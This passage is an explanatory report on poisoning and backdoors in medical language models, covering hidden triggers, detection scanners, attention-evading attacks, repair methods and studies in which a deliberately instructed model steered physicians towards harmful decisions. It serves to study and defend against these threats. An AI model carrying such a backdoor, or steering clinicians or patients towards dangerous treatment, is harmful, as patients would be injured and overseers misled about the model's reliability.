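Tian and Rizoiu also trained a small Qwen model on real Facebook posts claiming that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police had actually charged 24 people with deliberately lighting fires. The false posts made up less than 2 percent of the training text, a much smaller share than the false statements in the game experiments.

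Across three training runs, 15 of 36 answers about the fires said that police had made arson arrests, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral training and 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts. Only 7 of the 15 repeated the figure of 183, so an auditor searching for that number would have missed the other 8. Similarly, a model trained on reports of a fabricated drug trial might not repeat the invented percentages but still advise patients against the drug.

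#### Retesting after a repair

Direct questions can also make a repair look better than it is. In one experiment, researchers replaced all the true statements about certain capitals in a model's training data with false ones, then trained the model on the true facts. When asked directly, the model preferred the true capital at least 96 percent of the time, but it picked that capital in only 11 percent of games, slightly below chance. A clean model given the same extra training picked the true capital in 88 percent of games.

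Repair worked much better when the poisoned text had kept the true statements alongside the false ones, as would normally happen on the open web. The repaired model then picked the true capital in 83 percent of games. A hospital that repairs a suspect model should still retest both its factual recall and the tasks it performs.

It is unclear how far these findings apply to clinical care. Clinical decisions draw on many facts at once, and a clinician may notice a mistake. The game experiments also used an extreme amount of false text, about 35 percent of the training tokens for the two smallest models. The results are good evidence that a model's answers and decisions can diverge, but they don't show how often a poisoned medical model would pass a quiz and then draft a dangerous treatment plan.

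### Searching for hidden triggers

Since ordinary questions rarely contain the trigger, some researchers search for it directly. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran the TrojAI programme for this purpose from 2020. Teams built backdoor detectors, and independent evaluators ran them on models the teams had not seen. The final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes trigger inversion as arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions.

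Trigger inversion works backwards from a bad behaviour, searching for an input that causes it across many prompts. With images, the software can change each pixel slightly and keep the changes that bring it closer to such an input. This is harder with text, because words do not change in small steps and the number of possible phrases is enormous. Reese and colleagues conclude that traditional detection methods are obsolete and computationally infeasible for today's large language models.

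Detectors that did well in the competition also sometimes did worse on less reliable backdoors. In one round with language models, the best detectors from four teams perfectly separated clean models from backdoored ones, whose backdoors all worked more than 95 percent of the time. When the evaluators ran the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, performance varied widely, and the worst detector did only about as well as guessing. Weaker backdoors made little difference in an earlier round with question-answering models. But an attacker who wants to harm some patients, and doesn't care which ones, doesn't need a trigger that works every time.

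*Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) describes a scanner called BAIT, which looks for the attacker's planted output instead of the trigger. BAIT adds each token in the model's vocabulary to a set of harmless prompts and examines the probabilities of the tokens that follow. If the added token is the start of the planted output, a backdoored model tends to continue with the same words whatever the prompt. This method suits backdoors with a fixed output, but it would probably miss a medical backdoor that recommended the same drug in different words to each patient.

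*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) proposes a simpler test, in which the tester keeps feeding the model's output back to it as input. A backdoored model should then drift towards the malicious text it learned in training. In several open models, this test triggered backdoors more reliably than repeating a fixed prompt.

#### A test under realistic conditions

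Hughes and colleagues gave the defender the model's weights and a description of the behaviour to look for, but no training data, clean copy of the model or information about the trigger. Three methods that improve a prompt step by step never recovered a planted trigger. Instead, they found strings that bypass a model's safety training in general, which is a different weakness. The researchers suggest that unusual susceptibility to such strings could itself be a warning sign.

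Testing candidate triggers one by one worked much better. The researchers inserted each of about 24,000 tokens into about 150 prompts, giving some 3.6 million answers per model, and ranked the tokens by how often they led to the bad behaviour. This identified the trigger wherever the backdoor was effective. However, the researchers had included the planted trigger among the candidates. A real defender would have to guess it, and a list of single tokens would not include a trigger such as a patient's living situation or a particular way of describing pain.

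The planted behaviours, none of them medical, included answering harmful requests, labelling such requests as safe and writing negatively about a named person. A hospital could define a medical equivalent, such as recommending a drug the patient must not take, but it would have to decide in advance which of many possible harms to look for.

#### False alarms

Scanners will also flag models that nobody has attacked. TrojAI researchers found that ordinary models can develop accidental triggers by learning false shortcuts from their training data. If real backdoors are rare, even a fairly accurate scanner would produce mostly false alarms. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 1 in 1,000 models has a backdoor, and that a scanner catches 95 percent of these but wrongly flags 5 percent of clean models. Among 100,000 models, it would raise 95 correct alarms and nearly 5,000 false ones, so about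 98 percent of the flagged models would be clean.

### Inspecting the weights

A tester who has the model file can look for traces of an attack without prompting the model. For example, Yang and colleagues observed that poisoned fine-tuning tends to produce larger weights. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) developed a detector for adapters in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*. They calculated five statistics for each of four sets of weights in the attention mechanism, the part of a model that relates words to one another. A simple classifier used these 20 numbers to separate clean adapters from poisoned ones without error in three families of models with 2 to 3 billion parameters.

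The classifier had not seen the adapters in the final test, but it had been trained on labelled examples of both manipulated and unmanipulated adapters. A hospital would need a similar collection for the model it uses. The adapters were for general tasks such as reasoning and writing code, and the statistics may differ for one trained on clinical notes.

Whole models are harder to judge. Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis worked best on smaller models when the analyst had a reference set, and that traces of manipulation became statistically insignificant in large, complex models.

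*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) describes a scanner that combines weight analysis, a search for triggers and an inspection of outputs, and can work without a clean reference. Tanveer reports results for the 22 models on which he developed it, five of which had backdoors. The scanner classified four of those five as backdoored, and the fifth and all 17 clean models as suspicious. It is encouraging that no clean model received the more serious label, but the scanner did not clear any of them either, so a hospital would learn very little from a "suspicious" result.

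Lyu, who built the backdoored models that predict deaths in intensive care, also developed ways to detect backdoors from a model's internal activity. One relies on his finding that, in models that classify film and product reviews, a trigger word can draw an abnormal share of attention away from the words that matter. But he also designed an attack that manipulates attention directly, and the attention patterns in the attacked models were hard to distinguish from those in clean models. A detector that catches existing attacks may therefore miss one designed by someone who knows how the detector works.

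### Comparing different models

A hospital without access to a model's weights can compare its answers with those of other models. Abtahi and colleagues propose MEDLEY, a framework that runs several different models on the same case and shows clinicians where the models disagree, instead of merging their answers into one. For the slanted drug recommendations in scenario A2, they suggest combining GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and specialised medical models. Another version compares the current model with its predecessors, which could reveal a bias introduced by an update.

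Comparing the answers of several models doesn't require anyone to know the trigger, or even the correct answer. An attacker who poisons one vendor's data probably affects only some of the models, so the poisoned models' answers should differ from the rest when the trigger occurs. The test cases still have to contain the trigger, so the earlier calculation applies here too.

Models also disagree for reasons other than manipulation. Abtahi and colleagues note that even expert radiologists disagree on about 3 to 5 percent of cases. They propose that a hospital first measure the normal level of disagreement between models, then look for unusual concentrations of it, for instance in one group of patients.

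A rough calculation supports this idea. Suppose the models normally disagree on 4 percent of cases and a backdoor affects 100 of 100,000 cases. Total disagreements would rise from about 4,000 to about 4,100, which could be chance. But if all the affected cases belong to a group of 1,000 patients, disagreements within that group would rise from about 40 to nearly 140, which chance could not plausibly explain. The hospital would still have to examine the right group. If the system were already in use, 100 patients might have received bad advice before anyone noticed.

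Models from different vendors may not be independent. Several developers may have trained on the same false web pages or started from the same open model, in which case their models could all give the same wrong answer. If the models were compared, their agreement would then make that answer look more credible.

Abtahi and colleagues describe all their MEDLEY configurations as unvalidated. They have not measured how much computing power the system would need, how many alerts it would produce or how many of those would be false. They also leave open how clinicians would tell poisoning from a difficult case, and they call for trials before anyone relies on it.

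### Who could run these checks?

| Check | Access required | Models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger inversion, as in Reese and colleagues | Model file | Image models and general language models |
| Trying out candidate triggers, as in Hughes and colleagues | Very many prompts, and a defined bad behaviour | General language models, 1B to 70B |
| Feeding output back, as in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* | Prompts and answers only | Well-known open models |
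| Adapter statistics, as in Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | Adapter file, and labelled examples of clean and poisoned adapters | General language models, 2B to 3B |
| Combined scanner, as in Tanveer | Model file | 22 models, five with backdoors |
| Attention patterns, as in Lyu | Model file | Small models that classify reviews |
| Disagreement, as in Abtahi and colleagues | Answers from several models | None |

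Nobody appears to have tested any of these methods on a medical language model that gives advice. A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers could try all of them, if it had the staff and computing power. One that uses a vendor's online service can only send prompts and compare answers. The vendor has the model file and perhaps earlier versions to compare it with, so it is much better placed to look for a backdoor. But it would be investigating its own product, and Abtahi and colleagues note that regulators rarely require tests against deliberate attacks.

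## What would happen to patients, and has it happened?

A manipulated model that passes its tests harms patients only when someone acts on a wrong answer. When a clinician reads the answer, pharmacists, nurses or prescribing software may catch the error before it reaches the patient, but a patient using a chatbot at home may have no such help.

OpenAI says that more than 230 million people a week seek health advice in ChatGPT, according to *Здравеопазването се превръща в най-трудния изпит за изкуствения интелект*, the Bulgarian version of an early 2026 column by Bloomberg's Parmy Olson. This is the company's own count, and it presumably includes many trivial questions. The column also says that several hospitals, including Boston Children's Hospital, were testing a version for clinicians, so one supplier can reach patients both directly and through their clinicians.

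### From a false answer to an injury

A woman taking warfarin might ask a chatbot whether she can use ibuprofen for a sore knee and be told, falsely, that the combination is safe. She can buy ibuprofen without a prescription. The leaflet warns against taking it with warfarin, but she may discount the warning because of the chatbot's answer. A pharmacist would probably object if she mentioned the warfarin, but nobody will ask about it in a supermarket. Her last protection is to recognise the signs of bleeding and get help in time.

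In a hospital, there are more steps between the same answer and harm to a patient. A doctor who believes it still has to enter the order, and the prescribing software should raise an alert because warfarin is on the patient's medication list. A pharmacist then reviews the order and a nurse gives the drug.

| Step | Safeguard for a patient who asks a chatbot | Safeguard for a patient whose clinician reads the answer |
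|---|---|---|
| Reading the answer | Own knowledge; a second source | Clinical training; the patient's record |
| Deciding to act | A relative or doctor, if the patient asks one | Alert in the prescribing software |
| Getting the treatment | Leaflet; a pharmacist, if the patient mentions the other drug | Pharmacist's review; the nurse who gives the drug |
| First signs of harm | The patient notices and seeks help | Blood tests and observation on the ward |

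Most hospital safeguards check orders, so they offer much less protection against advice to do nothing. If a clinician follows a model's advice against a scan or a vaccine, there is no order to check. The resulting harm may also look like the normal course of a disease.

An error in a drafted note can weaken later safeguards. Suppose an AI note-taker leaves warfarin off the medication list and a busy doctor signs the note. If someone later prescribes ibuprofen, the prescribing software has no warfarin entry to check it against, and the pharmacist sees the same incomplete list.

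Other language models may then repeat what is in the note. The Straits Times' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate*, a Reuters report, describes a test of 20 models by Eyal Klang, Girish Nadkarni and colleagues. They inserted one fabricated recommendation into real discharge summaries. The models accepted it and passed it on almost 47 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for false claims from the discussion site Reddit. A falsehood in a patient's record may therefore spread more easily than one on social media, even if the next model's training data is sound.

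### Do clinicians notice?

Several experiments have tested how clinicians judge misleading output, but none used a model with poisoned training data. Their results apply to a poisoned model only to the extent that its output resembles the output in the experiments.

#### Steering experienced physicians

In October 2026, articles such as Yesil's *Adversarial AI easily manipulates expert physician decisions* (2026) reported that a conversational system could steer experienced doctors into dangerous choices. They were based on a preprint by Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026), *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*. The study had 225 participants from 42 countries and eight clinical disciplines, all with expertise in neurocritical care (intensive care for patients with serious brain conditions).

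The physicians made a series of diagnostic and treatment decisions on anonymised cases with a model's help. Each physician used the same model under two conditions without being told. In the adversarial condition, the researchers had instructed the model to steer the physician towards a harmful option, and in the aligned condition towards a correct one. Expert consensus determined which options were harmful and which were correct. The results cover 2,485 decisions where the model had a harmful or correct option to steer towards.

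| Result | Aligned model | Adversarial model |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians who made at least one harmful decision | 21 of 225 | 190 of 225 |
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Neither (calculated) | 15% | 26% |

After statistical adjustment, the difference in harmful decisions was 47 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 43 to 51. Physicians with more clinical experience were not clearly less likely to make harmful decisions. Of the 190 physicians who made a harmful decision with the adversarial model, 141 reported nothing unusual about it.

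Hudes writes in *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?* that only 2 of the 225 physicians detected the manipulation. Two did suspect systematic steering, but 49 of the 190 affected physicians, about a quarter, reported something unusual. In a hospital, that might be enough to start an investigation if somebody collected the reports.

The 47-point difference is between physicians whose model steered them towards a wrong answer and physicians in the control condition, whose model steered them towards the right one. It is not a comparison with physicians working without a model, some of whom would have chosen wrongly on their own. The physicians also worked on written cases, with no pharmacist or colleague to object, and Hudes notes that the preprint has not been peer reviewed.

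A poisoned model would probably be less persuasive than this adversarial model, which had instructions to pursue a goal throughout the conversation. A model trained on false articles might state its claim once and drop it when challenged. Still, the counselling model that Xia and colleagues poisoned learned to work towards a drug recommendation over three replies, so an attacker could train some of this persistence into a model.

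#### Errors in otherwise good advice

A smaller trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues more closely resembles the use of a model that is usually right. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its answers. They worked through six written cases and could consult GPT-4o. About 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six suggestions.

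Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis first?*, describes one of the errors. A woman had drooping eyelids, weakness that worsened during the day, and antibodies typical of myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease of the nerves and muscles. The AI suggested ALS, which is fatal, and supported this with an electrical muscle test that was not in the case.

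The physicians who could see flawed advice scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 84.9 percent. Only half of the suggestions were wrong, so if the two groups did equally well on the other cases, the loss on the cases with wrong suggestions could be about twice the 11.6-point difference. Everyone took the training, so the trial cannot show how much it helped, but it did not fully protect the physicians from flawed advice.

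Bihorac also describes a 2023 study led by Sarah Jabbour, which did compare clinicians' performance with AI to their own performance without it. Its 457 participants assessed cases of acute respiratory failure, and systematically biased AI predictions lowered their diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing them which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the prediction did little to correct this. The AI was not a chatbot, so the similar size of the effect in the two studies may be a coincidence.

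Checking a model's answer against published research helps only if the research is genuine. *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (Yesil, 2026) reports a trial in which well-written but fabricated research summaries persuaded acute-care physicians to act on them. If an attacker publishes false studies to influence a model's training, a doctor checking the model's answer might find those same studies.

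#### Advice in working clinics

Clinicians treating real patients do not always fully follow a model's advice. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a randomised trial published in 2026, experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts, which the system issued when it classified the information a clinician had entered as incorrect or harmful. The clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5 percent of these encounters, partly in 57.3 percent and not at all in 23.2 percent.

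These figures mostly describe responses to good advice, because the experts rated only 4.2 percent of the outputs as unsafe or inappropriate to any degree. They do not show whether clinicians rejected the unsafe outputs more often. The trial found no evidence that the system changed antibiotic prescribing, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect. Advice may therefore have less influence in a clinic than in an experiment that uses written cases.

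*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that such disagreement may put doctors at greater risk of losing a malpractice suit. A doctor who suspects that a recommendation is wrong would then have a personal reason to follow it, which would be a problem for any hospital that relies on its doctors to overrule the model.

### Do patients notice?

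Patients are less able to spot a false answer, and they have trouble getting good advice even when nobody has tampered with the model. Dubois's *I Invented a Headache to Test AI. Here's What I Found* describes a 2026 *Nature Medicine* study in which about 1,300 people used AI systems to work out what to do in 10 medical scenarios. They got the right guidance on how urgently to seek care only about 43 percent of the time, no better than with a Google search. Salisbury's *AI medical chatbots* (2026), apparently citing the same study, reports that chatbots reached the right diagnosis in only 35 percent of cases with real users.

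Incomplete descriptions explain part of this. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, the user's opening message left out relevant information. When Dubois described an invented severe headache, the chatbot asked him no questions, and one answer suggested lying down in a dark room, which would be dangerous for someone with bleeding in the brain.

Patients could sometimes avoid triggering a backdoor by leaving out details. Suppose a model wrongly describes warfarin and ibuprofen as safe to take together, but only when the patient lives in a care home. It would answer correctly if the patient never mentioned the care home, but software that passes the whole medical record to the model would include that detail automatically. This kind of trigger may therefore work more reliably when a clinician uses the model through such software, although there are also more safeguards in that setting.

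The *Nature Medicine* study did not plant false answers, so it provides little evidence about whether people would recognise one. Al Bayan's *لماذا يثق الناس في أخطاء الذكاء الاصطناعي أكثر من صدق الأطباء؟*, an Arabic newspaper article, describes a study that comes closer to testing this. Its 300 participants rated medical answers without knowing whether a doctor or an AI had written them. They trusted even AI answers of low accuracy and said they were willing to follow advice that could have caused serious harm. However, what people say they would do is weaker evidence than what they do, and as far as the article indicates, no participant had the condition they were asked about.

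### A worked illustration

The following hypothetical calculation assumes that someone has poisoned a model on one topic, and it follows one million consultations through the steps. All the percentages are invented.

| Step | Assumed share | Number left | What could replace the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations | | 1,000,000 | Usage records |
| On the targeted topic | 0.5% | 5,000 | A count of topics in those records |
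| Answered falsely | 20% | 1,000 | Tests of the poisoned model, if someone knows the topic and any trigger |
| Acted on | 30% | 300 | Trials with clinicians or patients |
| Injured | 5% | 15 | Follow-up of people who acted on the false answer |

The result is 15 injured people. Because the calculation multiplies its factors, a tenfold error in any of them changes the result tenfold, so the factor with the widest plausible range contributes the most uncertainty.

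The share of people who act on a false answer is uncertain, but the experiments provide rough estimates. If everyone behaved like the clinicians in the primary care trial, there would be about 10 injuries counting only those who followed the advice fully, and 38 including those who followed it partly. If 49 percent of decisions were harmful, as in Barrit and colleagues' study, there would be about 25.

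The share who are injured is the least known of the four. None of these studies followed patients who had acted on a false answer, and the risk depends heavily on the topic. One dose of ibuprofen may do a warfarin patient no harm, but a month of daily use could cause serious bleeding. An injury rate of 0.5 percent would lower the result to between 1 and 2 people, and a rate of 50 percent would raise it to 150. Clinical data on the particular error would improve the estimate more than another experiment on trust in chatbots.

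The calculation also ignores the errors a clean model would make. If a matched clean control gave false answers to 2 percent of the same questions, the attack would account for 13.5 of the 15 injuries. More importantly, the calculation assumes that the model is poisoned. A forecast for all medical models would require multiplying the result by the probability that a given model is poisoned, and nobody has a sound basis for estimating that probability.

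### How long it might go on

The total also depends on how soon someone notices the manipulation. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that detection would take 6 to 12 months for the language model altered through hospital feedback and more than a year for a model poisoned at the vendor. They suggest that the campaign with fake patients would go undetected for more than a year, or possibly forever.

These are expert estimates, not measurements. The longest is 3 to 5 years, for an organ-matching system, because there are few patients and their outcomes take years to appear. A dangerous drug combination could be detected much sooner if it caused obvious bleeding in one hospital.

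If the model in the illustration handled one million consultations a month, it would injure 90 people in 6 months and 180 in a year. If the injuries fell at random across 100 hospitals of equal size, about 86 hospitals would see none in a given month, 13 would see one, and only 1 would see two or more. Each hospital would also treat patients who bled for other reasons. Someone who combined the records of all 100 hospitals would have a much better chance of noticing the pattern, if privacy rules allowed it.

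### What has been observed

Chatbot advice has preceded serious injuries. The newspaper Al Bayan describes a man in his sixties who replaced table salt with sodium bromide after ChatGPT suggested it. He spent three weeks in hospital with hallucinations and paranoia. It also reports that a 35-year-old man in Morocco needed emergency care after following a chatbot's advice to treat haemorrhoids with rubber bands. Nobody appears to have attributed either case to manipulated training data. An ordinary model error, or a misunderstanding between the user and the chatbot, would be enough to explain both.

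Incident databases contain related cases. *AI Chatbots Spread Health Misinformation on Vaccines*, an entry in a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), collects news reports from June 2025 that Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini sometimes repeated debunked claims about COVID-19 vaccines or made up sources. The reports do not describe a deliberate attack, and enough people who believe these claims post them online for a model to learn them without one.

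Another OECD entry, *Chinese AI Language Models Polluted by Inappropriate Internet Content, Study Finds*, shows that unwanted web text gets into commercial models. Researchers at Tsinghua University, Ant Group and Nanyang Technological University found traces of pornography, gambling and spam in the vocabularies of models trained on Chinese web text, including GPT-4o. The spam was not medical and, as far as is known, was not meant to influence a model. It still reached a leading developer's training data, which makes deliberate planting more plausible.

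#### An invented eye disease

The reported case of bixonimania looks more like a planted medical falsehood. Researchers invented this eye disease, and chatbots then repeated it as though it were real. The invented material may have been in the models' training data, but a chatbot with live web search could also have found it while answering. A model may also make up details about an unfamiliar name because the user's question treats the disease as real.

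Live search would be a sufficient explanation, because models can accept false text they are shown. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) replaced the treatment in reports of real clinical trials with something else, such as heroin, mustard gas or a SIM card, and asked nine models what the evidence showed. The models overwhelmingly accepted the altered reports, though they expressed uncertainty more often when asked the question without a report. Even when the prompt encouraged scepticism, replacing the real treatment raised each model's average share of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points.

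The repeated answers alone therefore cannot establish that bixonimania entered any model through training. A tester could check by asking the same model again with web search turned off. Training would be the likely source if the model still gave details that appear only in the invented material, while search would be the likely source if it could no longer describe the disease.

Either way, bixonimania is evidence that invented medical claims can reach the public through chatbots, but without that test it should not count as a confirmed case of data poisoning.

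### Rare or undetected?

There does not seem to be a publicly confirmed case of someone poisoning the training data of a medical model in use. That could mean that such attacks are rare, or that nobody recognises them when they happen.

There are good reasons to expect few attacks. An attacker who wants to mislead patients can plant a page for live search to find. This is quicker than waiting for a developer to train on the page, and the attacker can more easily check whether it worked. Criminals who want money from a hospital can encrypt its records and demand a ransom. It is also harder to implant a precise medical error that survives all later training than to create the gibberish backdoor in the best pretraining experiments. And few hospitals have trained models on their own data for long, so the insiders whom Abtahi and colleagues worry about have had limited opportunities.

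But successful attacks would be hard to recognise, because models make many medical errors even without an attacker. In a February 2026 study that Dubois describes, ChatGPT Health chose the right level of urgency for only 48 percent of urgent cases, even though the researchers had entered complete information. A few more mistakes on one subject would hardly stand out. Most of the physicians whom the adversarial model misled reported nothing unusual, and those who noticed something could not have traced it to the training data.

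Incident databases are a poor substitute for such an investigation. The OECD's monitor relies on news articles and labels them partly by machine. Its vaccine entry gives articles on the same story three different labels: incident, hazard and background information. A database like this can record that a chatbot gave false advice, but not the cause unless someone has examined the model.

The formula for the chance that every test question misses a defect also shows how much we can infer from the absence of confirmed cases. If half of all attacks were discovered, independently of one another, the chance that 10 attacks would all stay hidden would be about 0.1 percent. If only 5 percent were discovered, that chance would be 60 percent, and it would fall below 5 percent only with 59 or more attacks.

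The lack of confirmed cases is therefore fairly good evidence against many crude attacks, such as one that makes a widely used chatbot recommend the same dangerous drug to everyone. Thousands of people would have seen the answer, including pharmacists who could recognize the danger. The lack of cases is much weaker evidence against a slight bias in one hospital's model or a backdoor that affects a small group of patients. The detection rate for these subtler attacks is unknown, and a hospital that has never looked for poisoning can't treat its lack of known cases as a sign of safety.

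## Can false data be filtered out, or its effects caught in the answers?

An attack may go unnoticed for months, so a good defence has to work even when nobody suspects a particular drug or disease. Developers can try to keep false text out of the training data, retrain a model that may have learned from it, or check each answer before anyone acts on it. Most tests of the first two approaches used attacks unrelated to medicine.

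### Choosing trusted sources

The simplest precaution is to take medical text only from collections that have editors or moderators. Alber and colleagues sorted the 22 parts of The Pile by how easily outsiders could add misinformation if someone collected the same data again. They classed seven as vulnerable, including Common Crawl, GitHub and YouTube subtitles, and the rest as stable. Most of the medical terms in The Pile come from PubMed, which is stable, so a developer who dropped the vulnerable parts would keep a good deal of the medical text but lose much of the everyday language patients use to describe their symptoms.

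A "stable" label describes how a source was moderated when the data was collected and does not guarantee accuracy. Wikipedia is labelled stable although anyone can edit it, and Alber and colleagues concede that vandalism of its less popular articles may go unnoticed. Project Gutenberg is labelled stable because nobody can now alter books published before 1919, but the medical advice in those books is a century old.

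Retracted papers also pass this kind of selection because they went through peer review and come from a trusted collection, and a copy made before the retraction carries no warning. *The Lancet* took 12 years to fully retract the 1998 paper that linked the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism. Developers can easily remove retracted papers by comparing identifiers with a list of retractions, but this doesn't remove web pages that repeat the findings.

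### Filtering documents and examples

Ordinary quality filters remove spam, gibberish and badly written pages. They score how a text is written, and a false medical claim can be written as well as a true one. "Warfarin and ibuprofen are safe together" differs from the correct statement by one word, so both get nearly the same score. Alber and colleagues asked for false articles that read like legitimate research papers. They suspect that AI safeguards rely too much on alarming vocabulary, which subtle medical misinformation may not contain.

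Yang and colleagues planted false entries in medical retrieval databases, then tried to stop their own attack by discarding text with high perplexity. This failed because the entries kept a fluent clinical style. Removing entries that differed from the other search results, or that matched the query suspiciously well, also left the attack's success rate high. These filters act when software retrieves a document, but a perplexity filter on training data would also miss false text that is fluently written.

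Filters for fine-tuning data have done little better. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test of four filters: three programs that look for unusual text, and a language model that judges the quality of each example. Most configurations found none of the poisoned examples, which an attacker had designed to extract confidential data.

Another method discards the examples that are hardest for a model to learn, on the assumption that poison is harder to learn than clean data. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) reports a test on 10,000 examples, 1 percent of which trained a Llama model to refuse certain requests. Removing the hardest half of the data eliminated 48 percent of the poison, about as much as deleting half the examples at random would. The poison was probably easy to learn because the model could already refuse requests. Fluent false answers about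 drugs might also be easy to learn, because they resemble true answers already in the model's training data.

### Rewriting the training examples

A developer can also have another language model rewrite every example, so no one has to decide which ones are poisoned. Halloran and Bhatt (2026) tested a version of this for fine-tuning data in *Be Kind, Rewrite*. For each example, their software finds similar harmless examples in a trusted collection and gives them to the rewriting model, along with the original and an instruction to make the text safe. The developer then fine-tunes on the rewritten set.

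They tested four open models against five kinds of backdoor. They also tested the models separately against poison without a trigger, which made up 2 percent of 5,000 examples. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the models complied with.

| Model | Backdoors, no defence | Backdoors, rewritten data | No trigger, before attack | No trigger, no defence | No trigger, rewritten data |
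|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 76.5 | 31.2 | 2.7 | 57.2 | 25.9 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 69.1 | 30.4 | 27.2 | 70.9 | 30.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.7 | 16.5 | 20.3 | 76.2 | 34.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.2 | 44.6 | 2.1 | 72.0 | 33.4 |

Rewriting reduced the backdoors' average success rate from 74.6 to 30.7 percent, or to 40.2 percent without the harmless examples. Halloran and Bhatt also prove that, under their assumptions, adding such examples makes a harmless rewrite more likely, but they do not establish how likely. After the attack without a trigger, the defended Llama 3.1 8B still complied with a third of harmful requests, compared with 2 percent before the attack.

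For the largest model, the total time for rewriting, training and testing rose only from 4.7 to 6.5 minutes, or 38.5 percent, and average scores on seven general benchmarks did not fall. Rewriting trillions of tokens for pretraining would take much more computation.

These results probably do not carry over to false medical facts. The poisoned examples in the experiments were answers that a safe model should refuse to give, which a rewriting model can often detect. A false claim that two drugs are safe together looks like helpful advice. To correct it, the rewriting model would need accurate information about those drugs, either from its own training or from a reliable document. Halloran and Bhatt suggest specialised collections of harmless text as a next step. Graf and colleagues found that about two-thirds of planted claims survived rewriting, which is further reason for caution. Rewriting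 could also introduce new errors, such as a changed dose in a clinical note.

### Repairing a trained model

A hospital that receives a finished model cannot filter the training data, but it may be able to train the model further. Alber and colleagues fine-tuned a poisoned 4-billion-parameter model with ten passes through a set of 16,407 medical questions and answers. They also tried prompting a poisoned model to follow evidence-based medicine, and giving it relevant abstracts from PubMed. None of these measures significantly reduced harmful output.

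Alber and colleagues call these tests rudimentary. Their models had not been trained to follow instructions, so a modern chat model might benefit more from all three methods. Their result also contrasts with Epifano's, in which training on correct medical answers removed most of the damage from emergent misalignment. A general tendency to give careless advice may be easier to train away than a specific false claim, especially if few of the new examples contradict that claim.

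#### Adding a backdoor in order to remove one

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to repair a model with an unknown backdoor. The defender trains a second backdoor into the model, using a known trigger, then removes it by training the model to respond safely when that trigger appears. If the two backdoors work through similar internal changes, removing the second should also weaken the original.

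The researchers found some evidence for this similarity. They recorded how each trigger changed a model's internal activity and compared the directions of the changes on a scale where 1 means identical. In the middle and later layers, pairs of backdoors of the same type scored between 0.8 and 1.0. Pairs of different types, such as a nonsense word and a Shakespearean style, scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

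They then tested the repair on backdoors that made models answer harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of these requests that Llama 3.1 8B answered when the unknown trigger was present.

| Unknown trigger | No repair | Extra training on safe answers | Dummy backdoor added and removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense word | 83.8 | 57.6 | 1.0 |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9 | 87.9 | 7.1 |
| Sentence structure | 77.8 | 24.2 | 2.0 |

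Two other models, with 7 billion parameters each, ended at 0 to 3 percent. The method also worked on models with 14 and 32 billion parameters when the researchers added the dummy backdoor during the original fine-tuning. Repairing a finished model took less than nine minutes on one graphics processor. Each figure comes from a single run of 99 test requests, so the true rate could be about 3 percent even where the result was zero. The repair also lowered one model's general quality score from about 4.6 to 4.1 out of 10.

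The main limitation for a hospital is that the defender has to know what the hidden backdoor does. When the dummy backdoor made the model produce insults and the hidden one made it answer harmful requests, the hidden one still worked in 48 to 84 percent of tests.

An experiment with arithmetic problems is a closer parallel to medical errors. A hidden trigger cut Llama 3.1's accuracy to 2 percent. After the researchers removed a dummy backdoor with the same effect, accuracy recovered to 70.5 percent, close to the model's normal level. It is unclear whether removing a dummy backdoor that causes wrong drug advice in general would also remove one that concerns warfarin in care-home residents. Iwahana and colleagues did not test medical backdoors or an attacker who had planned for this defence.

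### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

The last opportunity to catch a false statement is after the model has written it. Alber and colleagues built a check that compares answers with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of medical concepts joined by stated relations, such as "drug X may treat disease Y". They used BIOS, a graph that software had compiled from papers in PubMed. After they dropped synonyms, it contained 21,706 concepts and 416,302 relations. The check works as follows:

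1. GPT-4 extracts the medical statements from a passage and writes each as a triplet of concept, relation and concept. It leaves out vague terms such as "a medication".
2. A small language model trained on PubMed searches finds the closest concepts and relations in the graph, so that "lung cancer" can match "lung carcinoma".
3. The software looks for the resulting triplet in the graph. It accepts the statement if the triplet is there and rejects it if not.
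4. If the statement contains a negation, the software reverses the verdict. The graph has no relation in which aspirin treats haemorrhagic stroke, so the check accepts "aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke".
5. The software flags passages that contain rejected statements.

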